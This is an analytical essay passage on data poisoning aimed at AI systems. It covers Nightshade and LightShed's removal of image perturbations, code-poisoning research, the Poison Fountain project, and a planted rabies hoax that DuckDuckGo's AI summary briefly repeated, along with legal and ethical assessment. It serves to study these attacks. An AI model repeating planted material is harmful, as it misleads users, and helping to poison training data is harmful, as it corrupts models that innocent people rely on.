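*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds and removes such alterations. Because Nightshade and similar tools are public, the researchers could make as many altered pictures as they wanted and train a network to recognise the added pattern. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. In Shan and colleagues' own tests of Nightshade, a filter that compared pictures with their captions caught only 47% of the altered pictures, while wrongly flagging 10% of clean data.

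*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the network reconstructs the added pattern $\hat\delta$ and the program removes it by subtracting it from the picture: $x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$. This works because the protection tools add patterns that are more regular than the pictures themselves.

Nightshade's developers could change its pattern, but that wouldn't protect pictures that crawlers have already copied. An AI developer may not need a specialised program to remove the protection. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes how ordinary image-editing models can do this without any training on protected examples.

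Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade would be useful even if it could be detected, because developers who detected it would leave the pictures out, as the artists wanted. LightShed weakens this argument because it lets developers clean the pictures and train on them. Foerster, quoted by the University of Cambridge, says that artists who use such tools are "still at risk" of having their work used without consent. The LightShed researchers say they hope their work will lead to better protection.

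Owners of computer code may be able to protect it in a similar way. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes changes that leave code working but make it worse as training material. Once a dataset's owner had altered 10% of it, models fine-tuned on the dataset wrote clearly worse code. The owner of a complete dataset can easily alter that much, but someone who contributes a few files to a large collection cannot.

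### Poison Fountain

Futurism reported in January 2026 that Poison Fountain, the project that feeds crawlers faulty text and code, had launched the week before. The report drew on an interview in The Register, whose source said the project's members work for major US AI companies. Shan and colleagues want to push developers towards paying for licences, but Poison Fountain says in its statement that it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

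There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has damaged any AI model. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 110 of 158 samples of its text, about the same share as in its code. They traced 14 of its documents to Common Crawl, but all 14 came from the developer's own feed. The one independent site they checked had no record in Common Crawl. The FineWeb training set contains only crawls up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed.

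The project also seems to depend heavily on its developer, who wrote 54% of the posts in its Reddit forum. The faults in its data range from broken program logic to invented facts, so a model doesn't learn the same thing from all of them. The damage from such varied faults probably depends on the share of faulty data, and 14 documents are a negligible share of a web crawl.

Another Reddit group, r/poisonai, did change an AI answer. In June 2026 its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and for a while DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated the false story. According to news reports collected by the AI Incident Database, the summary cited web pages, which again suggests that the answer came from live search. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire.

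### Is protective poisoning legitimate?

Shan and colleagues defend this use of poisoning on the grounds of consent and the lack of other remedies. Artists can join opt-out lists or ask crawlers to stay away, but developers don't have to comply, and artists can't reliably find out whether they did. An artist who alters a picture before publishing it changes only their own work, and a developer that respects the artist's wishes won't train on that picture.

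This argument is weaker when a developer can't see the objection. Someone may copy an altered picture to another site, where the artist's instructions to crawlers no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's feed returns generated material even when a crawler requests the file where sites normally state their rules, so a crawler that would have obeyed a request to stay away never receives one.

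Poisoning can also harm people who had no part in the dispute. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* objects that polluting a well "rarely hurts only one person". If Poison Fountain worked, a programmer might get faulty code from a model without knowing why. The false captions in Shan and colleagues' simpler attack could mislead blind people, whose screen readers read captions aloud. The researchers overlook this when they write that the captions shouldn't affect normal users. Nightshade avoids this problem by keeping the captions true.

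Poisoning could hurt open research more than it hurts large companies. University groups and small developers rely on public archives such as Common Crawl and have less money for cleaning data or buying licences, whereas a large company can run LightShed. But a developer's good intentions don't amount to consent, and an artist who never agreed to training may object to an open dataset as much as to a private one.

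The case for Nightshade is stronger than the case for Poison Fountain because Nightshade marks particular works that their owners want left out of training data, while Poison Fountain aims to damage models in general. Both arguments depend on the poison having some effect, which many critics doubt. Zhang and colleagues found that, of 14 posts criticising such tools in pro-AI Reddit communities, six questioned whether the tools worked and none objected to them in principle.

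### What the law settles

Much of this is legally unsettled. The best-known lawsuits, such as Getty's against Stability AI and Disney and Universal's against Midjourney (both mentioned by the University of Cambridge), concern what AI companies may do with other people's work. A ruling for either side would not by itself decide whether an artist may publish altered pictures to spoil a model.

EU copyright law lets owners reserve their works from commercial text and data mining. This gives an opt-out legal weight but doesn't authorise owners to enforce it by poisoning data. The AI Act's rule on data poisoning applies to the makers of high-risk systems and doesn't address whether someone who publishes poisoned data is liable. Laws against computer misuse mainly address people who break into or disrupt a system. It is unclear how they apply to someone who puts a poisoned file on their own website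 for crawlers to collect.

Deceptive marketing is a clearer case because EU consumer law forbids traders from posing as consumers. That rule still applies when a company writes a fake review in the hope that a chatbot will read it.

### The four conditions applied

All these campaigns involve people who deliberately publish material for AI systems to take up. They differ in whether a model learned from it and changed as a result:

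| Case | Intent to affect AI | Control of some data | A model learned from it | The model changed as a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Likely, but disputed | Yes | Possible; its content is in Common Crawl | Not shown |
| Posts on r/biohackers | Yes, according to the moderators | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Hot-dog ranking and rabies story | Yes | Yes | Probably not; the answers came from live search | No, only the answers changed |
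| Nightshade in experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nightshade in commercial generators | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

Only the Nightshade experiments clearly meet all four conditions. Poison Fountain is attempted data poisoning, and so is the Pravda network if its owners want models to train on its articles. The rabies story is closer to a planted document that misleads a retrieval system, and DuckDuckGo's summary stopped repeating it without anyone having to repair a model.
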